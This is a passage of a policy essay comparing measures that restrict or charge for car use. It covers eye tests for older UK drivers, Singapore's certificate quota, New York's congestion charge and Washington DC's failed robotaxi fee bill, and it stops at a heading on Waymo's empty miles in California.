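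By late November, news reports said the government intended to go ahead with the tests. IBTimes UK's *Could Your Eyesight Cost You Your Driving Licence?* (2026) reported that they could affect nearly six million drivers, but that ministers hadn't yet announced the final arrangements. There has also been talk of cognitive tests for people over 70 (Reeves, 2026, *Elderly drivers may face mandatory eyesight laws soon*).

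The government's main reason for the tests is the number of people hurt on the roads. Its strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, according to *DfT Road Safety Strategy published* (2026). In Road Safety GB's *First details of new road safety strategy announced*, a government source also cited 1,600 deaths a year and a cost to the health service of more than £2 billion. None of these reasons involves self-driving cars.

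Road Safety GB adds that the UK is one of only three European countries that rely on drivers to report their own eyesight problems. That is a weak reason to change the UK's rules. *The licensing of older drivers in Europe*, an earlier comparison, found that Britain and the Netherlands had the lowest death rates for drivers over 65 among the three countries with the most relaxed procedures. Good roads may explain much of that, but the finding gives little reason to think that adopting stricter countries' rules would save lives.

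The case for eye tests is better than the case for dementia tests, but still mixed. After Florida introduced an eye test for drivers over 80 in 2004, the death rate for that group fell there but not in neighbouring states. However, other American research found that the benefit came from in-person renewal, and only for drivers over 85. A study described in EyeWorld's *Vision screening for older drivers not tied to lower collision risk* concluded that the loss of mobility probably outweighs any safety benefit. But many people who fail an eye test can buy new glasses and carry on driving, so fewer of them should end up walking or cycling.

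The European Union adopted a new licence directive in October 2025 to reduce road deaths. It calls for a medical check when people get or renew a licence, but lets each country accept a self-assessment from car drivers instead. Countries may also give people over 65 licences that expire sooner, so that these drivers are checked more often. Denmark, by contrast, has abolished its age-based medical check. Siren, Kjær and Ravn report in *Afskaffelse af lægetjek for ældre bilister skaber udfordringer for demente og pårørende* that car licences there now last 15 years whether the holder is 33 or 75. They warn that this leaves people with early dementia, and often their families, to decide when to stop driving.

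Stricter tests for older drivers seem much easier to introduce than rules that inconvenience everyone. Age UK supports the British eye tests, as do the optometrists, who would presumably carry out many of them. In a 2019 Japanese police survey, 80% of respondents wanted further changes to older drivers' licences, according to *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes*. But Japan met strong opposition when it required older drivers to display a special sign on their cars in 2008, and it dropped the requirement a year later, according to *Association Between Older Drivers’ Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan*.

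Researchers could measure the effect of Britain's test by comparing older drivers who are due for it with those still waiting. With renewals every three years, about two million would be due in the first year, while four million waited. They would also need to count how many people in each group are hurt while walking or cycling.

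## Singapore's limit on the number of cars

Singapore's government fixes the number of cars rather than the number of drivers, and makes people bid for the right to own a car. About a third of households own one.

### How the quota works

Nobody can register an ordinary car in Singapore without a Certificate of Entitlement, which the country introduced in 1990. The Land Transport Authority, or LTA, describes it as the right to own and use a vehicle for ten years. The Vehicle Quota System decides how many certificates are on offer and who gets them:

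1. Each quarter, LTA counts the vehicles that owners took off the register over twelve months and offers a quarter of that number as replacement certificates, according to LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement (COEs) Quota for February 2025 to April 2025* (2025).
2. It adds any growth the government allows. For cars, the permitted growth rate has been zero since 2018 and will stay there until at least January 31, 2028, as The Star (2024) reported.
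3. Twice a month, buyers bid for the certificates in each category. The highest bidders win, and they all pay the same price, called the premium.
4. After ten years, the owner either takes the car off the register or renews the certificate at the average premium of the past three months.

If owners give up 40,000 cars in a year and LTA allows no growth in the number of cars, it would offer 10,000 certificates in the next quarter, or about 1,700 in each of six auctions. Real auctions for Category A, which covers smaller and less powerful cars, are similar in size. In the second auction of January 2026, LTA received 2,303 bids for 1,301 Category A certificates, and the premium was S$109,501.

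The limit is somewhat flexible. In October 2024, LTA announced it would issue up to 20,000 extra certificates over several years, equal to about 2% of all vehicles.

### The price of a Corolla

The government also taxes the car itself. The main tax, the Additional Registration Fee, is 100% of the first S$20,000 of a car's import value and rises in steps to 320% of anything above S$80,000. LTA's *Cost (S$) For Cars Registered in Jul 2026* (2026) lists these charges for each model. The latest Category A premium is S$130,100, from the auction of November 18, according to Wong (2026), in *Mainstream cars see biggest drop for 2026 as record premium kills sales*. Together they give the price of a basic Toyota Corolla Altis:

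| Part of the price | S$ |
|---|---|
| Import value of the car | 19,070 |
| Excise duty and sales tax | 5,874 |
| Additional Registration Fee | 19,070 |
| Emissions surcharge | 7,500 |
| Basic registration fee | 350 |
| Certificate of Entitlement | 130,100 |
| Dealer's margin and other costs | 19,024 |
| **Total** | **200,988** |

The certificate makes up 65% of the price and taxes another 16%, so about 81% goes to the government. The certificate costs nearly seven times what the car was worth on arrival in Singapore. A real buyer might pay about S$3,000 less, because in July the dealer quoted that much less for the car and certificate together than for the two separately.

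Owners who scrap a car early get back part of the registration fee. The government has cut this rebate by 45 percentage points and capped it at S$30,000, according to The Online Citizen's *PARF rebate cuts unlikely to impact COE renewal behaviour, says Jeffrey Siow* (2026).

With the number of cars fixed, a cheaper car doesn't make owning one much cheaper. Jeffrey Siow, the transport minister, has said that inexpensive electric cars from China leave buyers with more money to bid for certificates. LTA has doubled the quarterly supply of certificates since 2023, but premiums have still risen. Affordable personal self-driving cars would probably have the same effect on bids. People who can't drive would also start bidding, which would push up the premium.

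### Why Singapore limits cars

Siow (2025) gives the fullest recent defence of the policy in *Response to the Adjournment Motion “Toward Certificate of Entitlement (COE) 2.0”*. Siow told Parliament that if every household owned a car, there would be around 1.5 million private cars, more than twice the current number. Roads already take up 12% of Singapore's land, and more roads would leave less for housing, schools and hospitals.

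Siow's predecessor, Chee Hong Tat, gave much the same reasons a year earlier and also cited congestion and carbon emissions. The exchange appears in the Leader of the Opposition's *Review of Zero Vehicle Growth Policy, Vehicle Quota System and Rebates* (2024). LTA said in *Current Vehicle Growth Rate to Continue until 31 January 2022* (2020) that the growth limit supports a "sustainable and liveable environment".

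None of these statements mentions crashes or self-driving cars. Officials discuss road safety elsewhere. LTA's *Thematic Focus Group Discussions and Shadowing Studies Deepen Public Engagement* (July 2026) summarises what members of the public had said about transport. People asked for lower speed limits and more priority for pedestrians to improve safety. When they discussed the quota, they talked mostly about how to treat cheap and expensive cars fairly.

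Singapore introduced the quota in 1990, when no self-driving car service existed, so it could not have based the decision on a comparison with self-driving cars. It has run the quota for 36 years on other grounds, although a few official statements can't prove that nobody in government ever thought about safety, and fewer cars probably do mean fewer crashes. In law, a certificate is a permit that the vehicle registrar issues under the Road Traffic Act, according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic (Motor Vehicles, Quota System) Rules*.

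Better evidence about the safety of self-driving cars would barely affect the argument for limiting cars because land is scarce. A personal self-driving car might need less parking near its owner's office, but it would add to traffic if the owner sent it home empty to avoid paying for a space.

### Who gets to own a car

As of September 2025, 274,000 households in public housing and 207,000 in other housing had at least one car, according to Siow's *Breakdown of Total Number of Car Ownership by Housing Type* (2025). Roughly three-quarters of Singapore's households live in public housing, so about a quarter of public-housing households own a car, compared with more than half of the generally richer households in other housing.

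Households that already held at least one certificate won 85% of the new car certificates, mostly to replace their only car (Siow, 2026, *Successful COE Bids by Households Already Owning at Least One Car*). A young family buying its first car is therefore bidding against people who have already arranged their lives around driving.

Jamus Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, wants the system to consider need, for instance by giving families discounts. Siow sympathised with parents of young children and people caring for someone in a wheelchair, but said that the S$30,000 to S$40,000 needed to help one such family could help many more if spent on transport credits. Siow also asked how many children a family would need to qualify, and whether it would have to give up the car once the children grew up.

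Governments answer questions like these for many other benefits, so they don't seem decisive. A bigger problem is that discounts don't create more certificates. Each family that wins a certificate because of a discount displaces another buyer, and the extra bidding raises the price for everyone without a discount. Transport credits avoid this, but they are a poor substitute for a car when a family's child can't manage a bus.

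LTA's own, more modest proposal would merge the two car categories, because the premium for mass-market cars has caught up with the premium for luxury cars and sometimes exceeded it, as Wong (2026) describes in *LTA proposes combining car COE categories, adding rebate-surcharge system*. Buyers of the cheapest cars would get S$15,000 off, and buyers of the most expensive would pay S$15,000 more. At current premiums, the discount is about 12%, which would make the system a little fairer but would not enable many more people to afford a car.

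For everyone else, the main alternative is public transport. *COE review* (Lee, 2026) reports that the certificates have raised about S$5 billion a year over the past decade, and that the government spends S$6 billion to S$7 billion a year on public transport. The certificate revenue isn't reserved for buses and trains, but Siow said that without it the government would have to fund them some other way. NewsDrum reported that public transport carried 64% of peak-period journeys in 2023 and that the government wanted to raise this to 75% by 2030.

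High prices are also moving cars from households to rental companies. The number of private cars fell from about 532,000 in 2021 to 516,237 in June 2026, the lowest since 2019. Over the same period, the number of rental cars rose from 67,990 to 97,567, and the total number of cars grew slightly. These figures come from Tabla's *High Costs Push Private Car Population to Lowest Since 2019* (2026), which also includes interviews with people who had given up their cars. One family of four was saving S$1,500 to S$1,800 a month and had got used to leaving home earlier. A product engineer missed being able to drive to Malaysia.

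### Paying to own and paying to drive

A certificate at the latest premium costs S$13,010 a year when spread over ten years, no matter how far the car is driven. That works out to S$4.34 a mile for a household that drives 3,000 miles a year, but only S$1.08 a mile for one that drives 12,000, even though the second household probably causes about four times as much traffic. Once people have bought the certificate, they save nothing on it by driving less.

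Charging by the mile would fix this. At S$1.30 a mile, someone driving 10,000 miles a year would pay as much as they now pay for the certificate. The light user's bill would fall to about S$3,900 a year, and the heavy user's would rise to about S$15,600. A flat rate would still be crude, since a mile at midnight causes far less congestion than a mile at rush hour.

Singapore has long had a partial version of this, called Electronic Road Pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads at busy times. According to Mothership (2024), LTA says the quota regulates ownership while road pricing "manages usage". A new version, ERP 2.0, puts a unit in each vehicle. It lets LTA add charging points without building gantries, and would also let LTA charge by distance.

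The government needs to limit cars less when it can control traffic better. Chee justified the 20,000 extra certificates on this basis, saying that the total distance driven had fallen by about 6% between 2019 and 2023, mostly because people travelled differently after the pandemic, and that the new system would make congestion easier to manage. If the extra vehicles drove as much as existing ones, total distance would still be about 4% below its 2019 level (0.94 × 1.02 ≈ 0.96). Singapore similarly added 10,500 certificates between 1997 and 2003, after introducing road pricing.

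Chee said in November 2024 that the government had not decided whether to charge by distance, but that doing so could allow more certificates. A complete switch from certificates to distance charges seems unlikely, because parked cars also take up land, which a charge for driving doesn't cover. A per-mile charge would also apply to people who have already paid for ten years of ownership, and they could reasonably feel they were paying twice.

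### The self-driving shuttles in Punggol

Singapore's public self-driving services are small and new. In Punggol, a housing district in the north-east, the ride-hailing company Grab runs one service with the Chinese developer WeRide, and the transport company ComfortDelGro runs another with Pony.ai. ComfortDelGro opened its free rides to the public on June 22, 2026, after an invitation-only trial that began in April (Wong, 2026, *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol*). The first route had three stops, and people made hundreds of bookings on the first day (Anand, 2026, *Punggol’s second autonomous shuttle draws hundreds of bookings on launch day*).

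Grab planned to let passengers book a direct trip between any two of its stops, and to start charging fares in the last quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). In September it announced that it would expand its fleet from 10 vehicles to 50 and consider areas beyond Punggol (CNA, 2026, *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50*). Grab was still offering free trial rides in early November, when one of its shuttles failed to give way to a woman and child at a pedestrian crossing. Grab is reviewing the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026).

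The shuttles seem designed to supplement buses and trains. ComfortDelGro's routes link homes with transport hubs and local amenities (Singapore Star, *Autonomous shuttle rial service launched in Singapore*). Someone who dislikes a long, hot walk to the station might take a shuttle there instead. That could make living without a car easier, but a route with a few stops can't replace most of the trips people make by car.

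Officials don't appear to have connected the shuttles with the quota. When Siow defended the quota in Parliament in November 2026, he listed public transport, taxis and private-hire cars as the alternatives to owning a car. He did say that since not everybody can own a car, the government tries to give as many people as possible "access to a car ride". Cheap robotaxis would serve that aim well, but so would cheap taxis with human drivers, and Singapore already has 61,250 cars for ride-hailing. Fifty shuttles will make little difference to household decisions about cars.

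The quota could favour robotaxis over private cars even if nobody intended it to. A certificate at the latest premium costs about S$36 a day. That works out to S$18 a trip for a household that makes two trips a day, but only S$1.80 a passenger for a taxi or robotaxi that carries 20 passengers a day. The operator of a busy fleet should therefore be able to outbid most households.

Rental and ride-hailing companies won less than 10% of car certificates in 2025, down from 26% in 2022, partly because they fear being stuck with expensive cars if certificate prices fall. Some buy existing private cars instead. A robotaxi company with no drivers to pay might bid more aggressively. The government would then have to decide whether robotaxi companies should compete with families for certificates. It took taxi companies out of the bidding in 2012, when they were winning up to a quarter of the certificates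 for smaller cars.

### Would other democracies accept a limit?

Singapore's government has made owning a car extremely expensive without first showing that any alternative was safer. Such proof was therefore not a legal or practical requirement in Singapore, but this is much weaker evidence of what voters elsewhere would tolerate. Siow admits that the system is "neither perfect nor popular". One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so ministers have had less reason than most to worry about losing an election over car prices. That probably doesn't fully explain why the system has survived, because Lim agrees that Singapore still needs certificates and mainly disputes how the government hands them out.

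Singapore's starting point matters at least as much. Only 40% of households there owned a car in 2013, before the share fell to about a third, so most families had no car to give up. In the United States, 92% of households have a vehicle, and nearly six in ten would have to give up every vehicle they have to bring that share down to a third. Most of them also live in places without anything like Singapore's trains, and reducing the number of cars would not by itself bring rail service to the suburbs.

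Other Asian cities also restrict car ownership. Beijing has allocated licence plates for petrol cars by lottery since 2011 to reduce congestion and pollution, and the odds of winning have at times been well below 1%. A lottery treats rich and poor alike, but it raises no money for public transport and gives people who badly need a car no better chance than those who hardly want one. Shanghai auctions its plates, as Singapore auctions its certificates. In Tokyo, people who want to register an ordinary car must show the police that they have an off-street parking space within two kilometres of home. This requirement comes from a 1962 national law meant to keep parked cars from blocking the roads. The law doesn't cap the number of cars, but it makes owning one more expensive where land is expensive.

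None of these rules depends on a comparison between human drivers and computers. Japan's is the most relevant to other democracies, because it has remained in force through more than sixty years of competitive elections in a car-making country where people love cars. It is also less demanding than a quota, since a household with a garage gives up nothing and everybody else pays only for the space their car takes up.

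## New York's congestion charge and Washington's robotaxi fee

Singapore and Japan make it expensive or difficult to keep a car. New York City instead charges both private cars and taxis for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. Washington, DC, has considered a per-mile charge that would have applied only to robotaxis, which probably crash less often than private cars.

### What people pay to enter Manhattan

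According to Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, driving a car into Manhattan south of 60th Street costs $9 at peak times, and the money goes to public transport. The charge began in January 2025. It falls to $2.25 at night, and drivers pay it only once a day. Someone who drives to work there at peak times 230 days a year pays $2,070.

Passengers pay 75 cents per trip in a yellow taxi and $1.50 in an Uber or Lyft. They also pay a state surcharge, dating from 2019, of $2.50 in a yellow taxi or $2.75 in an Uber or Lyft. A visitor who takes an Uber in and out therefore pays $8.50 in charges, almost as much as a private driver, and one who takes yellow taxis pays $6.50.

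The state legislature authorised the charge in 2019. It told the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, to raise enough to support $15 billion of investment in public transport. The legislature's main reasons were the poor condition of the subway and the cost of traffic jams, which also hold up ambulances. New York also needed federal consent, because federal law generally restricts tolls on roads built with federal money. It got consent through an agreement under the Value Pricing Pilot Program, which lets states try out charges to reduce congestion.

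Before New York could charge drivers, federal law also required an environmental review, which ran to about 4,000 pages and covered traffic, air pollution and the effects on poorer neighbourhoods. But nobody had to show that the subway was safer than driving, or that a computer drove better than a person.

Supporters do now mention safety. In October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul listed "safer streets" among the charge's benefits, along with less traffic and cleaner air, as quoted in *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026). Safer streets are plausible because fewer cars should mean fewer crashes, although the remaining cars may go faster. Even some of the other benefits weren't essential to the case for the charge. Charles Komanoff, a supporter, argued in August that it "was never about air quality", in a column listed on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page.

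The MTA counted about 27 million fewer vehicles entering the area in 2025 than it would have expected without the charge, a fall of about 11%. The charge raised $500 million that year (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). It raised that much because about nine in ten drivers still came. A charge high enough to keep nearly everyone out would have raised little money for trains.

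The political preparation took much longer than the review. Hochul suspended the $15 charge in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start and five months before an election, and brought it back at $9 after the vote. New York was also an unusually good place to try it, because 56.7% of the city's households don't own a car.

### The federal challenge

In February 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew federal approval and ordered New York to stop charging. His two arguments, neither of which concerned crashes, were that the pilot programme didn't allow a charge that left drivers without a free route into the area, and that New York had set the price to raise money rather than to reduce traffic.

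New York refused, and the MTA sued. Judge Lewis Liman ruled in its favour in March 2026, and the federal government appealed in June, according to Colon's *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (2026). The government now argues mainly that the agreement is a financial contract, so the case belonged in a specialised claims court, and that an agency has an inherent power to reconsider its approvals. New York's agencies answer that the government can't abandon such an agreement without justification, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*.

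The appeal was still pending at the end of November. By then the government had weakened its own position by advertising $100 million in grants for reducing congestion and listing "congestion, cordon, and parking pricing programs" as examples. The MTA's lawyer pointed this out to the court. Meyer and Colon note that the law requires the department to let cities apply for grants for such projects but does not require it to fund any, so the contradiction is slightly less stark than the MTA suggests.

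New York began the charge without saying anything about safety, and the federal government could end it the same way if it wins. The uncertainty could also deter other cities, because few mayors would want to spend years preparing a charge that the next president could cancel.

Legal claims about drivers' rights have done no better than the government's. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected two suburban counties' argument that the charge was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. That fits the earlier ruling in *Miller v. Reed* that losing one way of travelling doesn't amount to losing the right to travel. Cities seem to have considerable legal freedom to discourage driving by charging for it, provided the state supports them.

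### Washington's fee on robotaxis

Charles Allen, who chairs the transport committee of Washington's city council, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have allowed paid robotaxi services. After a ten-hour hearing in July, he published a revised version on November 10. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, compares the two:

| | May version | November version |
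|---|---|---|
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Fleet size | A cap that the city's transport department could raise | 200 vehicles per operator and 800 citywide, unless the council passed a new law |
| Personal self-driving cars | Developers must register and are liable for crashes | A study by 2028 |

For a company with 200 robotaxis, the startup cost would have fallen from $6 million to $165,000, or from $30,000 a car to $825. That would have made it much easier for a smaller company to compete with Waymo. But the tighter cap would have kept every company's service small. Rogers estimates that at least a third of a fleet may be charging, being cleaned or under repair at any time, so 800 permits might put about 530 cars on the street.

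The bill did require some evidence of safety before a company could carry paying passengers. To apply, a company would have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles of testing in the city. The testing would have shown whether the cars could handle Washington's streets, but very little about how often they crash. At the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's comparison, an average driver has about a 75% chance of covering 75,000 miles without such a crash.

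### How much would a robotaxi pay?

At 7.5 cents a mile, a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would pay $3,750 annually. Under the May version of the fee, it would have paid $7,500. Waymo's figures suggest that 50,000 miles is about right, since its cars drove roughly 90 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026 and its recall that year covered 3,871 cars.

A private car would have paid nothing under the same bill:

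| | Miles a year | Fee under the bill | Expected injury crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 50,000 | $3,750 | 0.034 |
| Private car with a human driver | 10,000 | $0 | 0.038 |
| Personal self-driving car | 10,000 | $0 | Unknown |

The crash figures come from Waymo's record and its human benchmark in other cities, so they may not apply exactly to Washington or to other companies' cars. By these figures, a robotaxi could drive five times as far as a private car and still be in slightly fewer injury crashes. If the city taxed both in proportion to their injury crashes, and robotaxis paid 7.5 cents a mile, human drivers would pay about 42 cents a mile.

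But there are better reasons for the fee, which wasn't meant to be a tax on crashes. Robotaxis are electric, so their owners don't pay the fuel tax that drivers of petrol cars do. Federal and average state fuel taxes add up to about 51 cents a gallon, or about 2 cents a mile for a car that does 25 miles per gallon. The robotaxi fee is about 5.5 cents a mile more than that. A robotaxi also takes up road space when it has no passenger, and its owner makes money from using public streets.

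Those reasons can justify charging robotaxis some fee, but they don't explain why owners of private electric cars should pay nothing per mile. The council probably wouldn't have left private cars out if their owners didn't vote.

With 800 robotaxis, the fee would also have raised only $3 million a year, compared with $500 million from New York's charge. Half of what remained after the city covered its costs would have gone to public transport. For the first three years, a quarter would have gone to retraining displaced rideshare drivers for jobs in the robotaxi industry, and a quarter to better transport for people with disabilities.

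That leaves at most $1.5 million a year for a transit system that costs more than $2 billion a year to run. If private car owners paid the same 7.5 cents a mile, 4,000 of them driving 10,000 miles a year each would pay as much as the entire robotaxi fleet.

### The vote on November 12

The committee voted down the revised bill two days after Allen published it (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Concern about jobs was a large part of the reason. Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and by then the presumptive next mayor, had said in October that it was "irresponsible" to rush legalisation during a jobs crisis, when AI was likely to displace more workers (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*).

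Even if the council had passed the bill, robotaxis would not have come to Washington quickly. The bill also needed funding in an approved city budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day congressional review, and then the transport department had to set up the permits. Rogers thought paid service was unlikely before 2028. A new council takes office in January, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

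Washington currently has no robotaxis and no tax on them. Nothing has changed for private cars, and their drivers still cause crashes.

### Why tax the safer car?

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley offer a political explanation. Experts have known for decades that measures such as higher fuel taxes, proper parking charges and traffic enforcement cameras would reduce the harm cars do. But 92% of American households have a vehicle, and most politicians are reluctant to annoy them. A robotaxi fleet has one owner, which can handle complicated rules and accounts for far fewer votes. A city might therefore be able to impose measures on robotaxis that it could never impose on all drivers.

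They also think the opportunity will be short, because new rules for robotaxis will become unpopular too once a lot of people rely on them. Uber, for example, started up in many cities where its service was illegal or in a legal grey area, and when officials tried to stop it, it got its customers to lobby for a change in the law.

The opportunity to set rules may be shortest for personal self-driving cars, because voters will own them from the first sale. Tesla says it will offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. Allen's revised bill would have delayed any rules for such cars until after a study due in 2028, when thousands of households might already have had a reason to oppose the rules. If the council wanted to charge these cars by the mile, it would have been much easier to announce the charge before anyone in Washington owned one.

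### What the two professors would do

Walker Smith and Wansley don't think robotaxis should be the first choice for a tax. They want people to pay for the harm they do to others however they travel, and propose a list of fallbacks for when that is politically impossible:

1. Charge for the harm done by every way of travelling.
2. If that fails, charge all motor vehicles.
3. If that fails, charge all vehicles in fleets, including taxis and rental cars.
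4. If that fails, charge all self-driving cars, whoever owns them.
5. If even that fails, charge robotaxis alone.

New York's charge is close to the second option, at least within a small area. Washington's fee was the fifth.

The professors think that if every vehicle were electric and a carbon tax covered the pollution from producing energy, the best way to pay for wear on the roads might be a per-mile charge that was higher for heavier vehicles. Until then, they would keep fuel taxes but adjust them for inflation and improvements in fuel efficiency. For congestion, they favour charges in city centres, tolls that vary with demand, and parking at market prices. They are more doubtful about a per-mile charge that changes from minute to minute, because it would need a device in every car that reported its location to the government, and Americans don't seem to want one.

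Robotaxis might also change the politics of parking. Politicians keep parking cheap because so many of their constituents need somewhere to leave a car. Robotaxis spend most of the day moving and can wait on private land, so if many people in a city used them, politicians could raise the price of parking and lose fewer votes. Poorer drivers would still be worse off, so the professors propose subsidising their robotaxi fares.

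They would also give money back. Suppose the government charged every car 7.5 cents a mile and divided the revenue equally among households, which drove 10,000 miles on average. Each household would get $750. One that drove 4,000 miles would pay $300 and come out $450 ahead, while one that drove 20,000 would pay $1,500 and come out $750 behind. The average household would break even, and everybody would still have a reason to drive less.

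The last part of the plan would greatly raise the minimum insurance that everybody must carry. South Carolina requires drivers to carry only $25,000 of cover for a single injury. In 1963 it required $10,000, equal to about $230,000 today after adjusting for medical inflation. California makes companies that test or deploy self-driving cars prove they could pay a $5 million judgment.

Crash rates matter most to the plan's higher insurance minimums, but the government wouldn't have to decide whether computers drive better than people. Insurers would work that out and set their prices accordingly. If self-driving cars have 80 or 90% fewer claims, they would cost much less to insure, and dangerous human drivers would cost much more. A person who drives as safely as a Waymo could keep driving and pay about what it costs to insure a Waymo. This seems a much better way to act on incomplete evidence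 than a ban, because insurers can adjust premiums every year as the evidence changes.

The rest of the plan doesn't depend on robotaxis being safer than human drivers. Walker Smith and Wansley think robotaxis could make roads safer, but they leave traffic injuries out of their analysis of taxes. They base their proposals on pollution, road damage, congestion and loss of privacy. Most of these would be worth charging for even if robotaxis crashed as often as human drivers.

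### When a tax makes things worse

The order of the list matters because people respond to taxes. Taxing only robotaxis encourages people to drive themselves or buy a personal self-driving car, which does some harm if those options are worse for everyone else than robotaxis. But robotaxis that are too cheap draw people away from walking, cycling and public transport.

Washington's fee was probably too small to do much harm of this kind. Waymo's cars in San Francisco drive without a passenger more than 40% of the time, according to the professors. If 40% of a robotaxi's miles are empty, a four-mile ride takes about 6.7 miles of driving. The fee in the November bill then adds 50 cents to the fare, or 2.5% on a $20 ride.

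If Washington's robotaxi fee led people to take 4% fewer robotaxi rides, and they drove themselves on all those trips instead, Washington would have two or three more injury crashes a year. This assumes that 800 robotaxis cover 40 million miles a year, 24 million of them with a passenger.

The cap could do far more damage. If there were demand for 1,600 robotaxis but the law allowed only 800, people would have to make another 24 million miles of trips some other way. Those trips would lead to about 90 injury crashes a year in human-driven cars, compared with about 27 in robotaxis, including crashes on the miles they drive empty. But if the passengers would otherwise have taken the Metro, the extra robotaxis would add most of those 27 crashes without preventing any. On these figures, the cap makes the streets more dangerous if more than about 30% of the robotaxi trips it prevents would have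 replaced trips in human-driven cars.

That seems likely in most of America, and probably in Washington too, although more than a third of households there have no car. A council worried about traffic would do better to drop the cap and raise the fee, which would at least allow the robotaxis that people value enough to pay for.

### Could unions accept it?

Walker Smith and Wansley predict that regulators will meet "less (or at least a different kind of)" resistance if they start with fleets. Washington's bill met a different kind of resistance. It gave car owners no reason to object, but people worried about drivers' jobs objected, and the bill failed.

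Unions have generally wanted robotaxis to arrive more slowly, and they have blocked bills in several states. Allen's revision was meant to win workers over. It would have let rideshare drivers bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally can't do under federal law. Rogers says no other city has tried to combine this with legalising robotaxis. The city could also have limited remote operators' hours and the number of cars each one oversaw.

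The retraining money was much less generous. If a full-time rideshare driver covers about as many miles as a robotaxi, 800 robotaxis could replace around 800 full-time drivers. The fund would provide at most $750,000 a year for them, or about $2,800 per lost job over the three years. Drivers could understandably have thought this was an unfair exchange for their living.

A better offer would cost more than the robotaxi fee could raise at first. Giving each of those 800 drivers $20,000 would take $16 million, more than the fee's entire revenue over five years. A small per-mile charge on all cars could easily raise this, but the council would again be imposing a charge that annoys most of its voters.

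If 800 robotaxis replaced only human driving, each year of delay would mean about 60 more injury crashes. That is a good argument for compensating drivers quickly instead of keeping robotaxis out. Their jobs still matter, because a lower crash rate doesn't help a driver who can't pay the rent.

### Does taxing robotaxis protect private cars?

San Francisco already taxes robotaxis. Its voters approved a tax on ride-hailing in 2019, which takes 1.5% of the fare for electric or shared rides and 3.25% for solo rides in petrol cars. Nevada taxes fares at 3%, whether the driver is a person or a computer. For a four-mile, $20 ride in an electric robotaxi, and the same trip by private car, the charges compare like this:

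| | Robotaxi ride | Private car |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 30 cents | Nothing |
| Washington, November bill | about 50 cents | Nothing |
| Nevada | 60 cents | Nothing |
| Central Manhattan at peak times, if robotaxis paid the same as Uber | $4.25 | $9 for the day |

Walker Smith and Wansley criticise San Francisco's tax for distorting the market in favour of private cars, though they like that it rises with the fare, and so roughly with distance and demand. Their own fifth option would also favour private cars, and they accept it only when nothing better is possible.

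The case for that compromise depends on whether private drivers are charged later, and New York's history is encouraging. It began charging taxi and Uber passengers in 2019 and private drivers in 2025, and the first charge doesn't seem to have stopped the second. Uber campaigned for the charge on private cars, presumably because its passengers were already paying and would gain from emptier streets. Robotaxi companies might do the same if they had to pay by the mile while private drivers paid nothing.

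San Francisco is less encouraging, because its private drivers still pay no such tax. A tax on a small industry can easily become permanent, especially once a city is used to spending the money. To make the fifth option lead to a tax on private cars, a council could write the later steps into the same law. For instance, robotaxis could pay 7.5 cents from the start, personal self-driving cars from the day they went on sale, and human-driven cars ten years later. Later councils would have to vote to repeal the law if they wanted to stop these steps.

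As another safeguard, the professors suggest a charge that rises automatically with a vehicle type's share of the market. If robotaxis do 7 cents of unpaid harm per mile, the charge might start at 1 cent a mile and reach 7 cents once they are common. Companies would know this before they invested, and regulators wouldn't have to fight for an increase after millions of people depended on the service. Allen's bill had a flat fee instead, and its fleet cap would have kept the industry too small for the difference to matter.

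### Charging private owners by the mile

Some governments have also started to charge private cars by the mile, beginning with electric ones. Hawaii, Oregon, Utah and Virginia let owners of electric cars choose between a fixed annual fee and a per-mile charge capped at the same amount. The cap removes the incentive to drive less for anyone who drives enough to reach it. Hawaii plans to end the choice in 2028 and make all electric car owners pay by the mile.

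In November 2025 Britain went further, announcing a charge of 3 pence a mile for electric cars and 1.5 pence for plug-in hybrids from April 2028. Someone who drives an electric car 8,000 miles a year would pay £240. Petrol drivers won't pay it, but they already pay roughly 6 pence a mile in fuel duty.

The charge is meant to raise revenue. Fuel duty brings in many billions of pounds a year, but this will shrink as people switch to electric cars, which also wear out the roads. The government didn't need to show that electric cars crash more than petrol ones, that any other way of travelling was safer, or even that the tax would be good for the environment. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expected the charge to reduce electric car sales by about 440,000 over several years, with other measures offsetting some of that loss.

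Britain is therefore willing to tax cleaner cars to raise revenue, much as Washington was willing to tax safer ones. But the British charge applies to private owners, which suggests that governments can sometimes impose such taxes on individuals as well as fleets. It may be enough that the people paying are still a minority. Only about one in twenty British cars was fully electric when the government announced the charge, so most car owners had little reason to object.

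## Whether robotaxis reduce car ownership: the evidence from California

A tax on private cars does less harm to people who can easily live without a car. If robotaxis already lead households to sell their cars, discouraging ownership would only speed up a choice they were making anyway, but if households use robotaxis and still keep their cars, it would take away something they want. California is the best place to look for evidence because Waymo has run a full commercial service there since August 2023 and has to report its miles to the state.

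### Nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty

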